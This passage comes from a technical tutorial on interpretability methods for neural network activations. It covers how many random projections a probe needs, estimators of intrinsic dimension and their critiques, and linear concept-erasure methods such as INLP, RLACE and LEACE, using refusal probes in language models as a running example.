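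Cloud C shows why one draw is not enough. With 11 projections, the average R squared is just over 90%, but individual draws vary, and about nine in ten fall between 82% and 95%. The rule for combining draws therefore changes the count:

- If the average has to reach 90%, the count is 11.
- If 19 draws in 20 have to reach 90%, the count is 18.
- If the researcher keeps only the best of 20 draws, four projections are usually enough.

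Because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, it is better to set the target at 90% of the distance from 0.5 to the AUC of the probe on the full activations. In an earlier example, a probe for refusals reached an AUC of 0.944, which gives a target of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for 90% of the AUC itself. When examples are scarce, the probe on the full activations may overfit and do worse than a probe on 50 projections, so an absolute target is safer.

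An average can also hide failures. Nanda and colleagues found that when they removed neurons, a few classes accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. A probe for refusals might reach the target overall but fail on one kind of question, so she should check each main group of questions separately.

### A count larger than the span of the data

The visual-cortex study shows how much the probe can affect the result. Using ridge probes on DeiT-S, a small image transformer, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf needed about 30,000 to 50,000 projections to match the full features across five benchmarks. They chose 30,000 as the default for their larger comparisons after checking on four networks that this barely changed the scores.

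No person or animal in their datasets saw more than 22,248 training images, and the largest training set came with at most 200 test images. The activations used for any one set of predictions therefore span fewer than 22,500 dimensions. By the recovery argument in the previous section, 22,500 random projections determine those activations exactly, so further projections add no information.

Matching the full features probably took more projections because of the ridge penalty. A ridge probe's predictions depend on the dot products between the activation vectors of different images. Random projections only approximate these dot products, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and the penalty discourages the large weights that would correct this error. If so, the count reflects how accurately the dot products must be approximated, and it can exceed the number of dimensions in the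 data.

### Random directions in place of trained concepts

Alongside their recovery proof, Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether concept bottleneck models depend on their concepts. They replaced the trained concept directions with random Gaussian ones, froze them, and trained only the final classifier, a single linear layer. They ran this test on CUB (a dataset of bird species), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and Elements, a synthetic set of coloured and textured shapes.

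On all four datasets, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier given the full activations. Trained concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. The comparison arguably favoured the trained concepts, because the classifier's training penalty pushed many weights to zero, and random projections spread the useful information over many inputs. The results are curves with no target score, so they do not give a projection count.

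The same paper has a sharper test of whether each score measures the concept it is named after. Each of the 36 classes in Elements corresponds to a known combination of concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept detectors on images that looked quite different from those in the task. These detectors were right about the concepts in the task images 77% of the time. A classifier trained on their scores identified the class correctly every time, but a fixed rule that treated each score as a measure of its named concept was right only 21% of the time. With detectors trained on labels from an automatic object detector, the classifier was right 100% of the time and the fixed rule 4%, where guessing would give about 3%.

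A trained classifier can use any information in its inputs, including information unrelated to the named concepts. Its accuracy on k numbers is therefore weak evidence that those numbers encode the concept, whether they come from random projections or badly trained detectors.

### Telling a property of the concept from a property of the cloud

Further checks can help explain a cloud's count. Clouds B and C from the previous section have similar counts, 9 and 11, for different reasons. Cloud B has only ten dimensions in total, while in cloud C the concept has an unusually large variance. The table gives the number of directions needed for an R squared of 90% in each case.

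| Measurement | Cloud A | Cloud B | Cloud C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projections, concept | about 3,690 | 9 | 11 |
| Random projections, unrelated low-variance label | about 3,690 | 9 | about 3,690 |
| Random projections after whitening, concept | about 3,690 | 9 | about 3,690 |
| Principal components, concept | about 3,690 | 9 | 1 |
| Directions learned from the label | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Clouds A and B have no preferred principal components, because the variance is equal in every direction that the cloud occupies. Those entries assume an arbitrary choice.)

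**Unrelated labels.** The researcher can use the same projections to predict labels unrelated to refusal, such as the question's length or language. A probe on the full activations should be able to predict these labels well, since otherwise a high count may only mean that the information is missing. If most of the labels need about as many projections as refusal does, the count is a property of the cloud of activations as a whole. If refusal needs far fewer, the count depends on something specific to refusal, but that may be its variance rather than its number of dimensions.

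She can also build labels from the activations themselves, such as each point's position along the 1st, 10th and 100th principal components. These labels are linear in the activations, so she can see directly how the count rises as the variance falls.

The most general version is to predict every coordinate at once. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the activations from the random projections, and its error fell steadily as they added more projections. They think this explains why the classifiers did so well. That is plausible, but reconstruction and classification would both improve with more projections even if the classifier needed only a small part of the activations. The reconstruction error at the point where the classifier first reaches its target would be more informative. A low error there would suggest that the classifier needs most of the activations,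 and a high error would rule that out.

**The number of classes.** Nanda and colleagues measured how many random neurons a probe needed to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy on four image datasets. They report the fraction of neurons that a probe can do without, which gives these approximate counts:

| Network (neurons in the layer) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
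|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (384) | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
| ResNet18 (512) | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| VGG16 (4,096) | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

The projection count for ResNet50 is eight times as high for flowers as for CIFAR-10. This difference appears to come from the tasks rather than from the different activation cloud each dataset produces, because a standard measure of similarity between the random subset and the full layer rose at about the same rate on all four datasets.

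Nanda and colleagues suggest that the datasets with about 100 classes need more neurons because they have more classes. But the pets dataset needs no more neurons than CIFAR-10, despite having almost four times as many classes. All of these networks had trained on ImageNet, which includes over a hundred dog breeds, so differences between breeds may account for a lot of the variance in the layer. That would lower the count, according to the formula in the previous section.

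A cleaner experiment would keep the images the same and change only the labels. CIFAR-100 is suitable because it has both 100 fine classes and 20 broad ones. A similar projection count for both sets of labels would suggest that the count is a property of the cloud, while a large difference would suggest that it depends on the task.

A count that was low because of the concept's variance will rise after whitening. Whitening needs many more examples than dimensions, however. The refusal study had only 784 activation vectors of 2,048 coordinates each, so whitening them completely would put every point at the same distance from every other and remove the structure a probe needs to generalise.

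The usual solution is to keep the top r principal components and whiten only those. A linear label within them then needs about 0.9r projections for an R squared of 90%. With r = 100, the whitened count is about 90 whatever the concept is. Because this count depends on the researcher's choice of r, it is useful only for comparison with the raw count. If the raw count is 11, the concept must lie mostly in high-variance directions, or many of the 100 components must have almost no variance.

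In the ResNet50 experiment, the top principal components did better than random neurons when both used less than about 20% of the layer's size, and about equally well beyond that. Differences between kinds of direction are therefore easiest to see when k is small, and comparing learned and random directions only at large k may miss a real difference.

Kitessa and Zhao made a careful comparison of this kind using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP ends with a learned projection, which in one version reduces 1,024 numbers to 768. They measured how well a ridge probe could recover the amount of detail in an image, in 12 bands from coarse to fine, before and after this projection. They then replaced the learned projection with 20 random ones of the same size. Compression alone explained the change, so the learned projection neither protected this information nor selectively removed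 it. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the test images while keeping the probes fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from training the probes.

For a yes-or-no label, comparing the number of learned directions with the number of random ones gives little information. A linear probe produces a single weighted sum, so one learned direction always does as well as the full probe, even if the network encodes the concept in several dimensions.

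Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure reveals errors in the measurement. The refusal study had 549 refused or confabulated answers. With 548 projections and an intercept, a linear probe has 549 adjustable numbers, enough to fit any labelling of those answers perfectly, so training scores at that size are no evidence that the projections predict refusal. The AUC for shuffled labels should average 0.5 on the test pool. If it is consistently higher, information about the test labels has probably leaked into training.

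One shuffle is not enough, because small test pools are noisy. With 29 refusals and 80 confabulations, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.06 by chance alone, so a single result of 0.6 is unremarkable. If the data include paraphrases, she should give all versions of a question the same shuffled label. Passing this test shows that the forecast is real, but not whether the count belongs to the concept or the cloud.

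### Predicting from the input alone

A language model's activations contain a lot of information about the prompt, and the prompt alone may be enough to predict the behaviour. An input-only baseline tests this by training a probe on the prompt's text, usually after a separate model has turned it into a list of numbers called an embedding.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research post on an earlier version of the preference probes, describes one such baseline. The experiment gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, let it choose which to do, and used the choices to assign each task a preference score. Linear probes then predicted the scores for topics that were not in their training data. The correlation was 0.82 for probes on the model's activations and 0.35 for probes on sentence embeddings of the task, which correspond to about 67% and 12% of the variation in the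 scores. Activations from the same model before it had learned to follow instructions gave a correlation of 0.63, so much of the predictive information was already present before that stage of training.

The embedding model in that comparison was very small, so the gap may be partly because it was worse at representing text. Gilg and colleagues later used a much stronger one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The probes on activations still did better for both language models in the study, and their lead grew on new topics. The paper notes that the baseline may have picked up some information about preferences, because it was trained on the same scores.

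A prompt that gave Gemma an evil persona also changed its preferences. Under the default persona, the probe on Gemma's activations scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The baseline was given the same conversations, including the persona prompt, but still scored harmful tasks lower, by 3.23 points under the default persona and 1.01 under the evil one. This is better evidence than a higher correlation, because the probe tracked a change in preference that the baseline did not.

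None of these experiments measured a projection count, but the baseline is easy to adapt. The researcher can draw random projections of the text embeddings, run the same sweep, and plot both curves together. If ten projections of the embeddings predict refusal as well as ten projections of the activations, the forecast provides no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the text. This is a real possibility for the refusals in the first section, which were all responses to questions about recent events.

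### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret a projection count:

- the model, layer, token position, dataset and ambient dimension
- the scaling of the activations, and the kind of random projection
- the type of probe, its penalty, and the method of tuning it
- the number of labelled examples and classes, and which related items stayed together when splitting the data
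- the score of the full activations, the target, and the time at which the researcher chose that target
- the values of k in the sweep, the number of random draws, the rule for combining them, and the spread between them
- the results for unrelated labels, whitened activations, principal components, shuffled labels and the input alone

Suppose that, in a report, 40 Gaussian projections of raw activations are enough, on average over 20 draws, to predict refusal with 90% of the full probe's advantage over chance. If question length needs 43 projections and the language of the question needs 38 in the same report, then 40 more likely describes the activation cloud than the number of dimensions refusal has.

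## Estimating the intrinsic dimension of an activation cloud

If every label needs about the same small number of random projections, most of the activation cloud's variance probably lies in a few directions. Researchers can study the cloud more directly by estimating its intrinsic dimension from the distances between activation vectors, without any labels, predictors or projections. (The "intrinsic dimension" of a training problem is a different quantity, which concerns a network's weights.)

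### Why distances to near neighbours reveal dimension

If points are spread evenly along a line, the number within a distance r of any one of them is proportional to r. On a flat surface the number grows as r², and in m dimensions as r^m. Doubling r therefore doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

Curvature makes little difference as long as the neighbours are close. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of cities on a globe. The area around any one city is nearly flat, so the number of neighbours within distance r grows roughly as r².

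The same rule applies to the distances themselves. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = r₂/r₁. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/t of the centre is the share of the ball's volume inside that smaller radius, which is (1/t)^m. Therefore

P(μ > t) = t^(−m)

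The median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's is 2^(1/m), where m is the intrinsic dimension. This is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred, so in a high-dimensional cloud the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. The formula doesn't include the density of points, because a higher density shrinks both distances by the same factor, but it assumes that the density is constant out to the second neighbour.

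### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this formula into an estimator called TwoNN. They used only two neighbours to keep the region of constant density as small as possible. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Find r₁ and r₂ for every point.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio μ.
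3. Average the logarithms and divide 1 by the result.

This works because ln μ averages 1/m. Facco and colleagues fit a line instead. They sort the ratios and, for each ratio μ, calculate F, the share of ratios no larger than μ. Since 1 − F should be about μ^(−m), plotting −ln(1 − F) against ln μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope m.

Here is the calculation for five invented ratios:

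| Ratio μ | ln μ | F | −ln(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.223 |
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1.4 | 0.336 | 0.6 | 0.916 |
| 1.7 | 0.531 | 0.8 | 1.609 |
| 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.0 | infinite |

The logarithms add up to 2.06, so the three-step estimate is 5/2.06, or about 2.4. The line fit has to leave out the last ratio, and the best fit to the other four has a slope of 2.9. A shortcut in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) uses only the median ratio, here 1.4, and gives ln 2/ln 1.4, or about 2.1. The three answers differ because five ratios are too few to give a precise estimate. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of points, or about 1 here. For the 784 activation vectors in Kazei's refusal study, it would be less than 4% of the estimate if the assumptions hold.

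### The Levina–Bickel estimator

An older method, which Levina and Bickel (2004) proposed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, uses more neighbours. For a point x, let T₁, …, T_q be the distances to its q nearest neighbours. (Most papers write k for this number, but here k is the projection count.) The estimate at x is

m̂(x) = [ (1/(q − 1)) · Σ ln(T_q/Tᵢ) ]^(−1)

where the sum runs over the q − 1 closer neighbours. The reasoning is the same as for TwoNN. The closer neighbours are evenly spread through the ball of radius T_q, so each logarithm has an average of 1/m.

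This gives one estimate per point, and the researcher must combine them. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) mentions two ways, the arithmetic mean and the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then inverts the result. With q = 2, the harmonic mean is the three-step version of TwoNN and gives 2.4 for the five ratios above. The arithmetic mean gives 4.4, largely because the ratio of 1.1 produces a local estimate of 10.5. The harmonic mean is safer when q = 2 because the arithmetic mean doesn't converge as the sample grows.

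### How linear measures differ

Effective rank is a different kind of measure. Besides the number of principal components needed for a set share of the variance, one version is the participation ratio. If λⱼ is the variance along principal component j, then

participation ratio = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

This equals n when n directions have equal variance and the rest have none. It falls towards 1 as a single direction becomes dominant.

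The table shows these measures for the three clouds and the trigonometric curve from the earlier section on predicting projection counts. Cloud A has equal variance in all 4,096 directions, cloud B has equal variance in only ten, and half of cloud C's variance lies in one direction.

| Cloud | Intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,687 |
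| B | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 4,096 | 4 | 3,277 |
| Trigonometric curve | 1 | 4,096 | 3,687 |

Linear measures can't distinguish the curve from cloud A because they depend only on variances. Their values for cloud C also differ by a factor of about 800, so researchers who report an effective rank need to specify which version they used.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, compared the two kinds of measure on the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. About 200 principal components accounted for 90% of the variance, whereas TwoNN estimated the dimension at about 18. TwoNN gave a far higher estimate for an artificial Gaussian cloud with the same covariances, and that estimate kept growing with the sample size. The covariances alone therefore do not explain the low estimate for the real activations. Ansuini and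 colleagues concluded that the activations lie on a curved surface.

### Scale, sample size and the choice of points

The estimated dimension of a cloud can change with the distance over which it is measured. Noise spreads points in every direction, so it inflates estimates from very close neighbours. Curvature and uneven density distort estimates from distant neighbours.

In the noisy version of cloud B, the variance of 0.001 in each of the 4,086 noise directions adds about 8.2 to the squared distance between any two points. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours were originally 1.50 and 1.61 away, a typical ratio for ten dimensions. With the noise, they are about 3.23 and 3.28 away, a ratio typical of about 44 dimensions.

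To check for this, researchers vary the scale and look for a range over which the estimate stays roughly constant. With TwoNN, they can discard points at random, which leaves the remaining neighbours farther apart. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Gride estimator, which can compare the distance to the 2q-th neighbour with the distance to the q-th, so no points need to be discarded.

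The choice of neighbourhood size does not always matter much. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used Gride on five language models and picked q by eye for each combination of model and text collection. The value was usually about 32, and halving or doubling it changed the estimates very little. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that Levina–Bickel estimates did not differ significantly between 5 and 1,000 neighbours and agreed closely with TwoNN.

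The sample size limits how small a scale the researcher can examine. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) note in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that the distance between neighbours in m dimensions shrinks only as N^(−1/m), where N is the number of points. Halving it takes 1,024 times as many points in ten dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. Ansuini and colleagues treat TwoNN estimates above about 20 as lower bounds for this reason. A small sample can also make the estimate too high. With 784 points on the trigonometric curve, most points have no neighbour on their own stretch of it, so the estimate exceeds the true value of 1.

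With a language model, the researcher must also decide which tokens' activation vectors make up the cloud. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of each 20-token passage, because only its activations can contain information about the whole passage. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) averaged the vectors over each sequence instead. These methods produce different clouds, which may have different dimensions.

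Pooling several classes can also give a misleading estimate. If half the points lie on a 5-dimensional surface and half on a separate 20-dimensional one, TwoNN gives about 8. Ansuini and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by estimating the dimension of each of seven image categories separately, with 500 images per category, and averaging the results. A researcher who compares refusals with other answers should use the same number of each, because points in the smaller group would otherwise be farther from their neighbours.

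### Rising and falling estimates

Ansuini and colleagues used this method to estimate the intrinsic dimension at successive layers of 14 image classifiers. In most of them the estimate rose through the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families it peaked at about 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer it was about 12 to 25, and networks with lower values there tended to make fewer errors on new images (the correlation with the error rate was 0.94). In a VGG-16 network with random weights, the estimate stayed nearly constant across layers. When the researchers trained a small network on shuffled labels, the estimate rose towards the output instead of falling.

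Ansuini and colleagues suggested that early layers remove variation that is irrelevant to the task, such as overall brightness, and that later layers compress what remains. To test the first idea, they added a random amount of brightness to each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which lowered the estimated intrinsic dimension of the images from about 13 to 3. Intrinsic dimension then rose in the early layers of a small network trained on the altered digits, but not in one trained on the originals. They compared this rise to whitening, because the network seems to shrink a few dominant directions, which makes the others more visible.

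*Pre-processing and Compression* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) extended the comparison to eleven image datasets and six networks, using the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours. On average, the estimated dimension peaked 35% of the way through networks trained on medical images and 57% of the way through networks trained on ordinary images. The peak estimate was about twice the estimate for the raw images, and the two were strongly correlated (r = 0.89).

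Valeriani and colleagues found an early peak in transformers too. In three protein models of increasing size, the estimated dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, then dropped to between 5 and 7 for much of the network before rising again near the output. In image transformers, it peaked at about 25 to 32 and then fell to about 22. Information about meaning, such as an image's class or a protein's distant relatives, was easiest to find where the estimate was low. Valeriani and colleagues describe the network as first expanding the data, then compressing it into a meaningful form, and finally decoding it to reconstruct the input.

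Cheng and colleagues studied language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation vector. Their estimates of intrinsic dimension were in the tens, with a main peak that usually began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. Within the peak, probes for grammar and meaning were at or near their highest accuracy, while probes for sentence length got worse. The peak largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words, and it was absent before training. Models whose peak began earlier tended to predict the next token better. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the peak marks a phase of abstraction, in which the model first extracts the grammar and meaning of its input.

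Cheng and Antonello (2024) found in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that layers with higher intrinsic dimension estimates were also better at predicting people's brain responses to language. *EVA* (2026), which presents a model of the immune system, likewise takes a higher estimate as a sign of richer features.

Valeriani and colleagues found meaning most accessible after the estimated dimension had fallen, but Cheng and colleagues found it most accessible at the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly due to methods, including whether activations were averaged or taken from the last token. Whatever the reason, a high or low estimate is not enough to identify the layer in which a network represents meaning.

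### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the estimates do not track intrinsic dimension at all. They therefore object to this line of interpretation, though they don't dispute the measurements.

The main argument concerns Lipschitz maps. A map is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Most network components are Lipschitz, including matrix multiplication, convolution, common activation functions, pooling and normalization. Standard self-attention, the operation through which a transformer combines information from different tokens, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. Operations whose output can jump abruptly, such as selecting the few largest values, are not Lipschitz.

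Schulte and Rügamer define the dimension at a point by how quickly the share of data in a ball around it shrinks with the ball's radius. If the share shrinks as r^m for very small r, the dimension is m. If the next layer f stretches distances by at most a factor L, it maps every point within r of an activation vector x to a point within Lr of f(x). The ball of radius Lr around f(x) therefore contains at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius r around x. This means the share around f(x) can't shrink faster than r^m, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the dimension. The dimension after the layer is therefore at most m, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

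If the true dimension can't rise, the early rise in the estimates must have another cause. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the estimates can't preserve the order of the layers if they go up while the true dimension stays the same or falls. This contradicts the common defence that the estimates are too low but still useful for comparing layers. Separate surfaces for each class of images wouldn't explain the rise either, because the theorem applies to each surface individually, and the estimates still rose when Schulte and Rügamer measured ImageNet classes one at a time.

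The same problem applies to the finding that the peak is twice the estimate for the raw images. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that networks do not reach the most compact representation possible, but a less compact representation has more coordinates without having a higher intrinsic dimension.

The theorem allows the dimension to fall, so it doesn't show that the estimated decline in later layers is an error. Schulte and Rügamer's statement that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension is therefore stronger than the theorem alone supports. But because the estimator gives wrong estimates for the first half of the network, its estimates for the second half are weak evidence.

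### Large errors in high dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer also tested TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator on data whose dimension they knew. For each of various dimensions, they drew 20 samples of 5,000 points uniformly from a ball. Both estimators underestimated the dimension, and the error grew rapidly with the true dimension. Changing the number of neighbours didn't remove the error. The ambient dimension made little difference when the true dimension was fixed at 50.

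The shortfall arises because even the nearest neighbours are relatively far away in high dimensions. A ball with one five-thousandth of the volume of a larger ball has 43% of the larger ball's radius in ten dimensions and 84% in fifty. A neighbourhood that large usually extends beyond the edge of the data, so the density within it is far from constant. This affects the peaks most because the estimates are highest there.

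### The exact dimension of a language model's activations is zero

For language models, a more basic problem is that the set of possible activation vectors has an intrinsic dimension of zero. A model has a finite vocabulary, so one could list every possible prompt of finite length, and therefore every activation vector that the prompts' tokens produce at each layer. A set that can be listed this way is called countable, and every countable set has an intrinsic dimension of zero. The definition above gives zero at any vector that occurs with positive probability, because the share of data in a ball around it never falls below that probability, however small the ball becomes.

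Schulte and Rügamer don't apply the countability argument to images. Stored images are also finite lists of numbers, but they regard this as a side effect of recording continuous light, whereas words are separate units to begin with. The distinction is reasonable if the question is about the scene a camera records. But the argument does apply to the digital images a network can receive.

For language models, the Lipschitz theorem adds nothing to the other argument, because if the exact dimension is zero in every layer, it never rises. The theorem matters most if one treats the inputs as continuous, as researchers usually do with images.

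### Entropy as an explanation

Schulte and Rügamer then examined what determines the estimates. They collected last-token activations for 10,000 passages from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1. For instance, if the distances to two neighbours grow from 1.0 and 1.2 to 4.0 and 4.2, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.05. The dimension for which such a ratio is typical rises from about 4 to about 14.

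They ruled out the number of coordinates as an explanation, because it is the same in every layer of these models, and the average angle between activation vectors, because it changed little. The vectors grew longer, but this can't be the whole explanation, because scaling every vector by the same factor leaves the distance ratios unchanged. In convolutional image networks, the vectors tended to get shorter with depth.

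Entropy gave a closer match. Let pⱼ be the share of the cloud's variance along principal component j. The entropy is

S = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

and it is high when the variance is spread over many directions. Raising e to the power S turns it into an equivalent number of equally important directions, which is 4,096 for cloud A, 10 for cloud B and 128 for cloud C. In the three language models, entropy rose and fell with depth in much the same way as the Gride estimates. Vision transformers and convolutional networks showed a similar match. A layer can raise entropy without violating any theorem, because it only has to redistribute variance among directions. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest interpreting the estimates as a sign of how variance is spread across linear directions.

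Two results from Ansuini and colleagues suggest that entropy can't be the full explanation. Their artificial Gaussian cloud had the same covariances as the real activations, and therefore the same entropy, but its TwoNN estimate was far higher. Entropy may explain why the estimate changes from layer to layer, but it doesn't determine the value. Training VGG-16 also greatly changed the TwoNN profile across layers, while the number of components needed for 90% of the variance followed a similar course before and after training. This second result is only indirect evidence, because the 90% count and entropy can behave very differently, as cloud C shows. A direct test would be to measure entropy in untrained networks and on shuffled text, where the estimates have no clear peak.

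### What an estimate at a stated scale can mean

The estimates describe a real property of the sample even though its exact dimension is zero. A layer of sand on a table is a finite set of grains, but at distances much larger than a grain it spreads out like a surface. Similarly, an estimate from activation vectors describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance over a certain range, and it may change at another scale.

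The Lipschitz theorem applies only in the limit of very small distances, so it doesn't prevent this kind of estimate from rising. For example, if 500 points lie on a strip that is 10,000 times as long as it is wide, nearly all of a point's close neighbours are ahead of it or behind it, and TwoNN gives about 1. If the next layer shortens the strip to a square, no two points move farther apart, but the estimate rises to about 2. The strip was two-dimensional all along, and the estimate correctly rises because the strip's width is no longer negligible compared with the distance between neighbours.

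The brightness experiment shows the same effect in reverse. Adding brightness as an independent source of variation can't reduce the digits' true dimension, but the estimate fell by 10 because brightness dominated the distances. Cagnetta and colleagues had already used a stretched coordinate to explain how an estimate could rise with depth when the true dimension doesn't. The objection therefore doesn't refute the whitening explanation. Early layers may well make existing coordinates of the data more prominent, even though they don't add new ones.

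Independently trained networks with very different designs show an early rise, which supports this modest interpretation. The results for random weights and shuffled text make it unlikely that depth alone produces the rise. Schulte and Rügamer agree that the estimates reflect something important about the geometry of activations. The pattern is weaker evidence for phases of abstraction. That claim depends on results from probes and brain recordings that change in the same layers, and Cheng and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work.

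Researchers who report such an estimate should include the number of neighbours, the number of points, how the points were chosen, and the entropy or participation ratio. They should also run the estimator on a Gaussian cloud with the same covariances as the activations, and on artificial data of known dimension with the same number of points. If the estimator gives 30 for data known to be 60-dimensional, an estimate of 30 for the activations could be just as far off.

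### Why these estimates cannot measure a concept

TwoNN, Gride and the Levina–Bickel estimator use only the distances between activation vectors. Their estimate doesn't change if refusal labels are replaced with question lengths or coin flips, so it can't measure how many dimensions encode refusal. Likewise, an estimate of 8 to 12 dimensions from activations on questions of factual correctness describes the cloud those questions produce, not how many dimensions encode correctness.

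Applying the estimator to the refusals alone doesn't solve the problem. The label then determines which points are included, but the estimate measures how refusals differ from one another, for example in topic or wording, rather than how they differ from answered questions. Suppose refused and answered questions lie on two parallel, flat, ten-dimensional sheets with a wide gap between them. The estimate is about ten for each sheet and for both together, but a single direction across the gap perfectly separates refused from answered questions.

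## Counting the dimensions that encode a concept

Counting the dimensions that encode refusal requires refusal labels. A common method is to fit a probe, delete the direction it uses, and repeat, counting the rounds until a new probe fails. Jin and colleagues show that this erasure count can be two even when the concept occupies a single direction. They distinguish it from four other quantities that people also call the dimension of a concept.

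### Five quantities

- **Generating dimension** is the number of hidden variables in the rule that produces the label.
- **Sufficient linear dimension** is the smallest number of directions whose readings contain everything the activations reveal about the label. Formally, it is the smallest r for which some matrix B with r columns makes the label Y independent of the activation vector X once XB is fixed.
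- **Cross-covariance rank** is the rank of the matrix of covariances between the activation coordinates and the label. It depends on how the researcher codes the label as numbers, and it is at most one if the code is a single number.
- **Guarding rank** is the smallest rank of a linear edit that stops a stated class of predictors from recovering the label. If the edit turns X into XT, its rank is the rank of I − T.
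- **Erasure count** is the number of rounds of probing and deleting before a new probe fails.

These quantities can differ. Suppose activations form a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction, and nine of the directions each carry an independent feature. The label is positive if at least five of the features are positive. The generating dimension is nine. The sufficient linear dimension is also nine, because any one feature can decide the label when the other eight split evenly. But the average activations of the two classes differ only along the sum of the nine features. No linear predictor works once that direction is removed, so the other three quantities equal one.

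Suppose instead that the label in the same cloud is whether a point's projection onto some plane lies far from the centre. The generating and sufficient linear dimensions are both two. The two classes have the same average, so linear predictors fail from the start and the other three quantities are zero. The guarding rank against predictors of every kind, however, is two.

### Iterative nullspace projection

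Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the best-known erasure procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a yes-or-no label, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Replace every activation vector x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w). All activations now have the value zero along w, so this classifier is useless.
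3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations. If it beats always guessing the more common label, return to step 2.

INLP was originally meant to protect attributes such as gender, not to measure dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe word vectors, which a linear classifier could initially separate into male-associated and female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, though a small neural network still reached 85%. They used 300 rounds for biographies represented by the language model BERT.

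They also compared ten directions that INLP learned with ten that people chose, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Removing the learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for the chosen ones. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

A new probe that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones may still predict the label because it picks up the same signal in a different mixture, so its success doesn't necessarily mean that the concept has another dimension. According to Jin and colleagues, a 2026 study of video models used the number of successful perpendicular probes as an estimate of a feature's dimension.

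### Removing a yes-or-no concept in one step

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) tested whether encoding gender requires many directions. Its method, RLACE, trains a linear predictor to recover the label against an adversary that removes a fixed number of directions, chosen to make the predictor's loss as large as possible. The table shows the results for BERT's activations on biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

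| Directions removed | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| 1, chosen by INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100, chosen by INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| 1, chosen by RLACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Removing one well-chosen direction erased gender as well as removing about a hundred did, and it harmed predictions of profession much less. The 2022 paper therefore rejects the earlier hypothesis that encoding gender takes many directions.

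*LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction is enough. It proves that, under any convex loss, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" half follows because a linear predictor's average output for a class is its output at that class's average activation. With a convex loss, replacing the outputs within each class by their average can't increase the expected loss. So if all classes share one average activation, a constant output is at least as good as any linear predictor.

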